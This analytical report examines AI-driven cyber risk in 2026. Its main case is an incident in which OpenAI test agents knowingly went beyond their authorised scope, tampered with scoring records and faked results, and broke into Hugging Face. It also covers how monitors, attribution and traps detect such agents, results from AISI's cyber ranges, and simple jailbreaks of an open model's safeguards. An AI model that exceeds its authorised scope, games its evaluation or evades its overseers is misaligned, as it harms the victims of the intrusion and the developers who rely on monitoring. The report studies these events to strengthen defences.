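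Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the 17,600 actions failed. A human intruder with that record would have given up, but these agents lost almost nothing when an attempt failed. A barrier that stops 999 out of 1,000 attempts would still let about 18 of the 17,600 through. Hugging Face concluded that “machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders” (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*).

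The agents were harder to spot than their 17,600 attempts would suggest, because the attempts did not have independent chances of being caught. If each had had an independent chance of one in a thousand of setting off an alarm that somebody acted on, the chance of no such alarm would have been about one in 45 million. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem for the Cloud Security Alliance, writes in a post for the training organisation SANS that the early probes each looked too minor to escalate. If one such probe falls below the threshold for escalation, thousands of them will too, unless somebody looks at them together.

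### A hunter is a chain too

A hunter has to record the agent's activity, recognise it, decide to act and have the means to stop it. Several hunters may back each other up, but each one fails if any of its steps fails. If each of the four steps works 80% of the time, the hunter succeeds 41% of the time. A stronger model helps most with recognition, but even perfect recognition would raise the success rate only to 51%.

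OpenAI's defence failed at the decision stage. On 27 June the tool recorded the activity and the responders correctly identified its source, but they let the run continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over Artifactory as administrators, yet the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the message board meant. A better model could perhaps have explained the danger to them, but it is hard to blame the June failure on the lack of a model capable of detecting the agents.

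OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote quite openly about their actions. OpenAI had also monitored their runs poorly until then. An employee told Booth that the company did not monitor evaluations by default, although it watched its internal coding agents closely. But OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight, and an alert does little good if the person who gets it lets the run continue. The more important change may be that OpenAI now expects the people on duty to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

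Hugging Face's detection process worked, but slowly. The company uses a language model to sort its security signals, and a combination of those signals revealed the intrusion. According to noze, several layers of Hugging Face's security system had produced signals during the attack, but nothing had connected them or raised their priority in time. The agents had been taking secrets from the company's servers for more than two days when they lost access. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

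Detection limited the damage partly because the agents were doing little damage. They apparently did not want to destroy anything, and two days would have been far too long if they had. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agents sent every destructive command to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they had opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test.

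### When the best models refuse to help

After detecting the agents, Hugging Face had to work out what they had done. It first gave the logs to leading commercial models, which were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable according to noze. The logs were full of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a company investigating a break-in from someone planning one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says it did in hours what would normally take days. The work included decoding the agents' disguised traffic, which revealed four times as many stolen secrets as a simple search of the logs.

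METR and Redwood's investigators ran into the same problem inside OpenAI's offices. Filters meant to block hacking hindered their analysis until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters.

In an emergency, a defender's capability lead therefore depends on the best model it is allowed to use. Hugging Face had no lead, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI describes as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, with its tendency to refuse hacking tasks deliberately reduced. Hugging Face still succeeded with a weaker model because reading logs is easier than breaking into a company and because it had the evidence, including some of the agents' own logs, which it recovered from an outside computer they had used as a base.

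Removing the safeguards for everyone would be a poor answer, since attackers can claim to be investigators too. Hugging Face itself says that its experience is no argument against them. One alternative is to approve defenders in advance. OpenAI (2026) reported in its first statement on the incident, on 21 July, that it had brought Hugging Face into a programme of this kind, but by then the attack had been over for eight days. The other alternative is to keep a capable open-weight model ready. Lee recommends testing one before an emergency and doubts that a process for requesting exceptions can replace it. Hugging Face found that using an open-weight model also kept the stolen credentials in the logs on its own systems. A small firm may not have the hardware or staff for this, but it can call in a specialist who does, so one well-equipped defender can do this part of the work for many firms.

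### Spotting the agents, finding their owner, switching them off

Detection was not best-shot in the full sense, in which one defender's discovery protects everyone, because Hugging Face's discovery did not protect even OpenAI. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, agents broke deeper into OpenAI's infrastructure, took control of a cluster and read 956 stored secrets. Some of them ran on a different internal model and regained administrator access with keys that the earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI had read a warning that Hugging Face published three days before, but Hugging Face could not name the source in it, so OpenAI did not know that the warning was about its own agents.

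*Attribution*, finding out whose agents they were, required evidence from both companies. Hugging Face had traces of the break-in but didn't know which model was responsible, and had already reported the matter to the police. OpenAI knew its agents had misbehaved and had a file of stolen credentials, but didn't know that a break-in had followed. When the companies compared notes on 20 July, the credentials matched, as did the address of OpenAI's Artifactory and an account on an outside service, both of which Hugging Face had found in its investigation. Attribution was closer to a weakest-link problem with two contributors, because if either company had kept poor records or refused to talk, the other's good work would not have been enough.

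They talked by choice. Booth reports that the new AI safety laws in California and New York require companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The Hugging Face break-in fell far below those thresholds. A lower threshold would make attribution depend less on goodwill, though it would not have helped OpenAI notice its agents sooner.

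Hugging Face and OpenAI each handled part of the shutdown. Hugging Face defended its own systems by revoking credentials, closing the flaws and rebuilding about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to have the agents locked out of the customer's computer they had used as a base. But the agents themselves ran on OpenAI's machines, where Hugging Face could not stop them. OpenAI began stopping the test runs within six hours of the alert on 19 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. These were the easiest conditions for a shutdown, because one company controlled all the computers that the models ran on.

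Hugging Face may also have been lucky. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect an outside process ended the runs. As a result, Hugging Face had far fewer agents to lock out on 13 July than had attacked it two days earlier.

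### Had the agents gone rogue?

Some experts object to the word "rogue". In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, says that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it". He thinks it cheated, which he distinguishes from running amok. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model had developed malicious goals.

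Woodward is right about malice, but the agents did not simply do as OpenAI had asked. The test instructions told them to use one specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they did anything else. METR's investigators found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway because it seemed useful to the group. They acted outside what their developer had authorised, and from 8 to 19 July they were outside its effective control, so they meet the definition of a rogue agent. However, they were an easy kind to stop because they never moved to computers that OpenAI did not control. One of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and thinks it might be the last.

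The argument about the word matters less for detection than what the agents were trying to hide, and from whom.

### A quieter agent

The agents tried to deceive the automated scorer. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied were clearly interested in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, and as far as the investigators could tell, these were all small and obvious tests. But OpenAI found little sign that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers. They wrote openly in their chains of thought, and their messages overloaded the server that carried them. An agent that expected people to hunt for it would presumably behave differently.

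If the agent made 176 attempts instead of 17,600, with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off an alarm each time, its risk of setting one off would fall from near certainty to 16%. But if each attempt also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting in, its chance of success would fall to 16% too. An agent that relies on trial and error therefore gives up much of its chance of success by making fewer attempts. A more capable agent would give up less because it could tell in advance which attempts were worth making, so the July agents are probably a poor guide to how noisy a stronger agent would be.

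Defenders can make it harder for agents to stay hidden by setting traps. Lee's post recommends scattering fake credentials, accounts and servers, because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones and legitimate users have no reason to touch them. If traps raise the chance of an alarm to one in 50 per attempt, the quiet agent has a 97% chance of setting off at least one alarm in its 176 attempts. The July agents picked up leaked credentials wherever they found them and tested whether they worked, a habit that such traps exploit. OpenAI is now adding similar tripwires to its research systems.

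The case is also unusual because OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do at full strength. In later experiments, it found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. The July attack is therefore weak evidence about how often a released product would do this, but better evidence about what a similar model could do without its safeguards, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove.

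Much of the account depends on what the two companies have chosen to report about themselves. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents. The outside investigation also leaves gaps. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, working on seven questions they had agreed with the company, mostly about the week from 7 to 13 July. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and response had been adequate. The investigators could not run the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they state that, except where noted, this took out nothing important to their conclusions.

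The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They had some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). People could not read that much in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running the model. METR warns that these assistants often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators caught no assistant lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. This is an example of the problem of shared blind spots, and a second reader built on another company's model would have been a useful check.

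### Hunters outside the companies

OpenAI and Hugging Face were both looking at their own systems. On 23 June 2026, less than three weeks before the break-in, *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) proposed that investigators independent of both the developer and the victim also search for rogue agents. They would use *open-source intelligence*, which means drawing conclusions from information that anyone can obtain. Investigators already use it to document human rights abuses and track the spread of weapons. The paper lists twelve traces that an AI system outside human control might leave, based on a literature review and interviews with 14 experts. It recommends starting with three kinds of search.

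One way to search for rogue agents is to collect conversations that users have posted online and look for scheming or deception. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience does this and has documented hundreds of incidents. Another is to watch internet infrastructure for unexpected connections or copies, and especially for traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. An agent that relies on one of those models must keep contacting the company that runs it. The third is to compare what a system tells its operators with what it does.

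Probably none of these would have caught the July agents first. Their conversations took place inside OpenAI, so no user could post them. The agents ran on OpenAI's own machines and had no need to contact another provider. Unexpected connections were the best clue, but Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of spotting these as low unless regulators give the hunters access to private data. The agents did leave traces in public by storing stolen material in public datasets on Hugging Face and passing data through public websites. An outsider could probably have helped most by finding the 14 leaked credentials, which were in a public dataset, before the agents did and warning Hugging Face.

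The proposal is better suited to an agent that has left its developer's machines, since such an agent must find computing power elsewhere and no developer is watching its chain of thought. Bollinger and colleagues considered this kind of escape less urgent than an institution's legitimately deployed AI system gradually exceeding its limits, because current systems had not fully shown the abilities that an escape requires. The events of July weaken the case for that ranking, because the agents got out, found credentials and took over outside computers, although they never moved themselves.

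Bollinger and colleagues want an international network of monitors that does not depend on AI companies for money or permission. Its main strength would be independence. It would use different data from the companies and have no product to protect, so it would be less likely to miss the same things they do. They acknowledge that public information cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, that nobody had tested the methods on a confirmed incident, and that an agent running entirely on local machines would leave few traces outside. The network might also detect an agent that everyone else had missed, but it would still need the owner of the computers to switch the agent off.

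## Breaking into the least-guarded network: the UK's simulated company networks

A rogue agent that needs a computer to run on can choose which network to attack, so it only needs enough skill to break into the easiest network worth entering. Better AI systems elsewhere don't make that network safer. AISI tests this skill on *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model must take over without human help. In April 2026, a model took over a small, weakly defended range for the first time. By November, two newer models took over a hardened range in every completed run.

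### The small network

The small range, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, and the designers left weaknesses that form a route from the first step to the last. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, completed the route in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

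A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, which The Decoder describes as a simulated industrial control system. The first version had failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

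An agent with a 30% success rate that tried ten networks like The Last Ones would take over at least one with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, if its attempts were independent. The success rate depends on how many tokens the attacker uses. AISI let each run use up to 100 million tokens and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so a model that fails with one token limit may succeed with a higher one.

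### The hardened network

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The main difference from The Last Ones is that nobody planted a way in. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim is to test whether a model can find an attack path by itself.

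AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

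The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could be below 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still succeed in 12 straight runs about one time in 20. The difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters, though, to an agent that can try again for $168.

### What the ranges leave out

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the limits of the Zero Energy test. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public can do with GPT-6.2 Astra. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so it had fewer ways in but was also less complex to navigate. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, so in effect they began as an attacker who already had a foothold, although they had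 no login credentials.

The foothold matters because breaking in from outside may be a separate, harder step. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen that treats breaking in separately from attacking with a foothold. With a stolen employee credential, Claude Mythos gained administrator control on every attempt. It was also the only model in the test to break in without one. AISI plans to separate the two starting points in the next version of its range.

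However, real footholds are not very scarce. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also found leaked credentials.

The most important omission is that neither range had people watching the network and responding, so a model could set off alarms without consequence. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team. Models may also be improving more slowly at staying hidden than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and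 exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evasion it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

A large company with a security team on duty day and night can take some comfort from the lack of defenders in the ranges, but that lack makes the ranges more realistic for a small organisation where nobody checks the logs over the weekend. According to Thesis9, AISI regards the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

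### How far behind is the agent?

An agent running on an open-weight model lags behind the models that set these records. Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the first closed model that scored as well as a given open model and counting the months between the two models. Their estimates differ mainly because they use different tests.

Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months at hacking comes from its index of cyber ability. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on the index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI compared an earlier version, GLM-5.2, with closed models. Given five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On the cyber ranges, it matched one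 released almost seven months before it. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI trusts the range comparison less because it has only a few ranges, and because a stall can mean either that the model could not do the next step or that it could not keep a long plan going.

Estimates of general ability give shorter lags. Epoch AI put the average at about three months in October 2025 and about four months in early 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each record-setting open model with the earliest closed model that has the same score on the Intelligence Index, which is run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This method gives a lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

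The shorter figures probably understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an older comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, but breaking into an unfamiliar network is more like taking a secret test.

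An agent may also be closer to the frontier than its model is. An agent is a model plus a *harness*, the software that feeds it information and carries out its actions. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* argues that a good harness can bring a smaller model up to frontier performance, and gives the example of the Czech company Aisle, which used a cheaper model to reproduce Mythos's results in finding software flaws. Open models are also cheap to run. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a cyber range costs about 85 dollars with Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of one Opus run buys 71 DeepSeek runs. If each run had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 76%. But repetition does not help a model that lacks a skill needed for one of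 the steps, and each failed attempt on a guarded network risks discovery.

### An escaped model starts with no lag

If a copy of the best closed model escaped its developer's control, it could have an advantage over most defenders. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards that limit its help with hacking, and it reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. A firm without that approval would be defending itself with a restricted version of the model attacking it. If the developer had never released the escaped model, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, the firm would have no equally capable model to defend itself with.

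The escaped copy would then fall another month behind the newest frontier models every month, unless it could improve itself or steal a newer model. After about six months, its hacking skill would be roughly level with that of the best open-weight models available at the time. An agent that can switch to each new open model would stay about the same distance behind the frontier. The extra danger from an escaped frontier model is therefore greatest in the first few months, when defenders have had the least time to prepare for what it can do.

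An agent might also rent access to a closed model under a false name or through an illegal reseller. This would also avoid the lag, but the agent would still face the model's safeguards, and the developer could close the account.

### The lag sets the date

Write F(t) for the ability of the best model at time t, L for the lag, and θ for a fixed danger threshold. The trailing agent's ability is F(t − L). If the best model reaches θ at time T, then

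the trailing agent reaches θ at T + L

That date doesn't depend on how far the best model has advanced by then. Epoch AI found a general lag of four months, or 8 points on its index, which implies progress of 2 points a month. If progress became three times as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the best model would be 24 points ahead of the agent, instead of 8, when the agent crossed the threshold. The agent would still cross it four months after the best model did.

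Constantin dates AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy to 10–13 November 2026. Adding the lags to that date gives a rough idea of when other agents could do the same.

| Agent | Lag | Able to take over Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped copy of GPT-6.2 Astra | None | November 2026 |
| Open-weight model, shortest general estimate | 3 months | February 2027 |
| Open-weight model, AISI's range for hacking | 4–7 months | March–June 2027 |
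| Open-weight model, on secret tests | 8–10 months | July–September 2027 |

These dates could be slightly late, because GPT-6 Astra, which came before GPT-6.2 Astra, could already take over the network. They could also be too early. AISI measured the lag against closed models released up to February 2026, and warns that open models may not repeat the large jumps in hacking skill that came in April.

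One of those jumps does seem to have spread on schedule. In April, Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software flaws from start to finish without human help. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but they also cite a US government centre that had assessed GLM-5.3 twelve days earlier and ranked it as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The two Anthropic announcements were a little under six months apart, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate. Closed models kept improving during that time, but GLM-5.3 still reached the threshold.

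### When the threshold moves

The opposing view is that the danger threshold will rise as defences improve. A network that was easy to enter in April may be harder to enter in November if its owner has closed the gaps and added AI monitoring. Some definitions of the threshold already allow for this. Under OpenAI's framework, a model counts as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. What counts as hardened depends on the defences of the time, so a model that would be Critical today might fall below the threshold if defences improve enough.

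Suppose the best model's ability rises by g points a month and the threshold by s points a month, where s is smaller than g. The trailing agent then crosses the threshold

L / (1 − s/g)

months after the best model does. With a lag of six months and a fixed threshold, defenders have six months. If defences improve half as fast as models, they have 12 months. At nine tenths of the speed they have 60, and if defences keep up fully, the agent never gets there. The lead becomes much more valuable when defenders use it to raise the threshold. Moving the threshold does not delay an escaped copy, whose lag is zero, but it can eventually leave that copy behind if the copy has stopped improving.

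But each network has its own threshold, and an agent has to meet only the lowest one among the networks it can find and would gain from entering. If 95% of networks improve as fast as the models do and the other 5% never change, the trailing agent still gets into the 5% after six months.

A single round of hardening also gives limited protection. Zero Energy was much better defended than The Last Ones, and AISI expected it to remain difficult for some time. In about seven months, the best models went from beating The Last Ones occasionally to beating Zero Energy every time. A firm that improved its defences by the same amount would have gained, very roughly, seven months. It would then have to improve them again or have someone monitor the network, a defence the ranges have not yet tested.

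It is harder to establish how fast real defences are improving. Schneier on Security argues that attempts to control access to capable models are futile and that the best AI should go to defenders. That would help defenders who can use it, but Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, doubts that they can yet use AI as freely as attackers do. Martin reports that Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep pace. An attacker can accept that an agent will break things on somebody else's network, but a hospital cannot accept that on its own, so its AI defender will probably have to ask permission more often.

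In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the lower cost of attacking largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. People, not rogue agents, directed these attacks, but the attacks fit the fixed-threshold account better than the moving one, since models well behind the frontier were good enough against targets that had not changed.

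### A water authority in Pennsylvania

NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place. Small utilities are an obvious concern, and some have been far less secure than The Last Ones.

In November 2023, hackers took over a controller at a pumping station belonging to the water authority of Aliquippa, a town of about 9,000 people near Pittsburgh. The station regulates water pressure for two nearby townships. The hackers put a message on the controller's screen saying that equipment made in Israel was a legitimate target. The US government linked the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In a joint advisory, US and Israeli agencies said the group had been getting into internet-connected controllers of this type that still had the manufacturer's default password or no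 password. The agencies later counted at least 75 compromised devices, 34 of them in American water and wastewater systems.

The hackers didn't need AI or any knowledge of Aliquippa. They were looking for a brand of equipment, and the authority happened to own some. Herley argues that attackers struggle to find the vulnerable few, but that difficulty gives little protection to a device that anyone can see from the internet. A new password would have made a difference to Aliquippa, but giving a well-defended company a better AI model would not have.

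A pump controller has almost no computing power, so it would be a poor place for a rogue agent to run. An agent would have reason to attack one only to cause disruption or to gain a means of threatening people. Breaking into the controller was also not enough to cut off the water. An alarm went off, and the authority's staff shut down the automatic system and ran the pumps by hand.

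## Finding software flaws and fixing them: the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Unlike a default password, which anyone can look up, a software flaw has to be discovered. Discovery is a best-shot task because one good finder can tell the software's maker, who can write a repair, or *patch*, for everyone. Installing the patch is a weakest-link task because every machine without it stays open to attack, however many others have it. A capability lead should therefore help a great deal with discovery and much less with installation.

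In April 2026 Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that build or maintain important software, instead of releasing the model to everyone. It judged that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and it wanted these organisations to repair their code before attackers had anything similar.

### Who got the model

Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations on 2 June.

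A short list of partners is a reasonable choice for a best-shot task. Billions of people run software from a few makers, so when Microsoft finds and repairs a flaw, its customers don't have to look for it. The model also found flaws that extensive earlier searches had missed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and it let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

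In October Anthropic replaced the partner list with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) confirms that its public models block most security work, as Hugging Face had found in July. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50. At the lowest level, meant for purely defensive work such as responding to a break-in, they blocked 46. At the next level, which covers authorised test attacks, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as without safeguards. A defender who wants to know whether a flaw is exploitable may therefore need the same access as a professional attacker.

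### More flaws than anyone could check

The partners found flaws at an unprecedented rate. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the programme had turned up more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in its first month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

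By October, Anthropic had reported a total of at least 129,000 verified flaws for April to July. The Hacker News notes that this figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and that Anthropic thinks the true effect is at least five times larger. Outsiders cannot check either number or tell how many of the flaws the partners have fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that flaws Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own code and quietly patches never appear in Anthropic's public records.

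The open-source part of the programme is easier to judge. Anthropic itself scans the code, pays outside security firms to check what the model finds, and reports confirmed flaws to each project's *maintainers*, who look after the code and are often volunteers. It also publishes a running count. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserved the wording of the count's first version, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

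| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. Some of that gap is delay, since many of the reports were still recent in November. But a model that found flaws twice as fast would not have led to more patches, because the people checking, reporting and patching them were already behind. By November the outside firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 of the flaws reported to maintainers had been through that check. Anthropic acknowledges holding back many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them.

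### The argument over the results

VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, has been the programme's most persistent critic. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts only 217 repairs and calls the result a staggering failure. Cornelißen explains that Garrity counted the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. Anthropic's figure seems the better measure of safety, but it is still only 12% of the flaws reported.

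Garrity's point about severity is better supported. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had scored. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Claude's ratings are therefore little help to a volunteer who has time to fix only two flaws in ten and must choose which.

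The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a similar experience. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours on five flaws that Mythos had reported as confirmed and accepted only one, which was of low severity. Anthropic later began a service that sends reports straight to projects that ask for them, without a human check. VulnCheck says that of the 34 such reports curl had published by November, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. These results don't contradict Anthropic's figure of 94.2% valid findings, because that figure covers only what the outside firms checked and includes real bugs that maintainers see no reason to fix.

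In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, security technologist Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. If he is right about Mythos, the defenders' lead was smaller than it looked, and attackers with ordinary models could already have been finding the same flaws. His objection to the withheld details is weaker, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would let anyone exploit it.

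### From a patch to a safe machine

Anthropic notes that the existence of the 629 patches does not mean people have installed them. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* measured how long installation takes for flaws that attackers were already known to exploit. Organisations took about 55 days from a patch's release to fix half of these flaws, and about 8% were still open after a year. The following year's edition found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws in devices on the edge of a network, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways.

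Suppose defenders find and patch a flaw H months before a rogue agent could find it, and owners fix half of the remaining machines every h months. The share still open when the agent arrives is

open share = 2^(−H/h)

With a head start of seven months, the upper end of AISI's estimate of the lag, and a half-life of two months, 8,800 of 100,000 machines (8.8%) are still open. This share depends only on H/h, the ratio of the head start to the half-life, so halving the time owners take reduces it as much as doubling the head start. That may be easier for owners than staying fourteen months ahead would be for AI developers.

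The formula underestimates how much remains unpatched after a year. A half-life of 55 days would leave 1%, but Verizon found 8%. Its figures seem to fit a population in which most owners patch fairly quickly and about 7% hardly ever do. The table shows how many of 100,000 machines are still unpatched after seven months, with and without such a group.

| Half-life of unpatched machines | All owners patch eventually | 7% of owners never patch |
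|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 29,700 | 34,600 |
| 2 months | 8,800 | 15,200 |
| 1 month | 780 | 7,700 |
| 2 weeks | 3 | 7,000 |

Faster patching helps a great deal if everyone patches eventually. If some never do, it soon stops helping, and even a longer lead can't bring the number of unpatched computers below 7,000. That is still plenty for an agent that needs only one computer to run on. But an agent trying to run on a hundred thousand has lost 93% of them, which is a real gain for defenders under a total-effort rule.

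The calculation also counts the head start from the day the patch comes out. If the maintainers need three months to write the patch, only four months of the head start remain, and with a half-life of two months, 25,000 machines are still unpatched when it ends. Anthropic found in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, which would use up little of the head start, but that average can include only flaws they had already patched.

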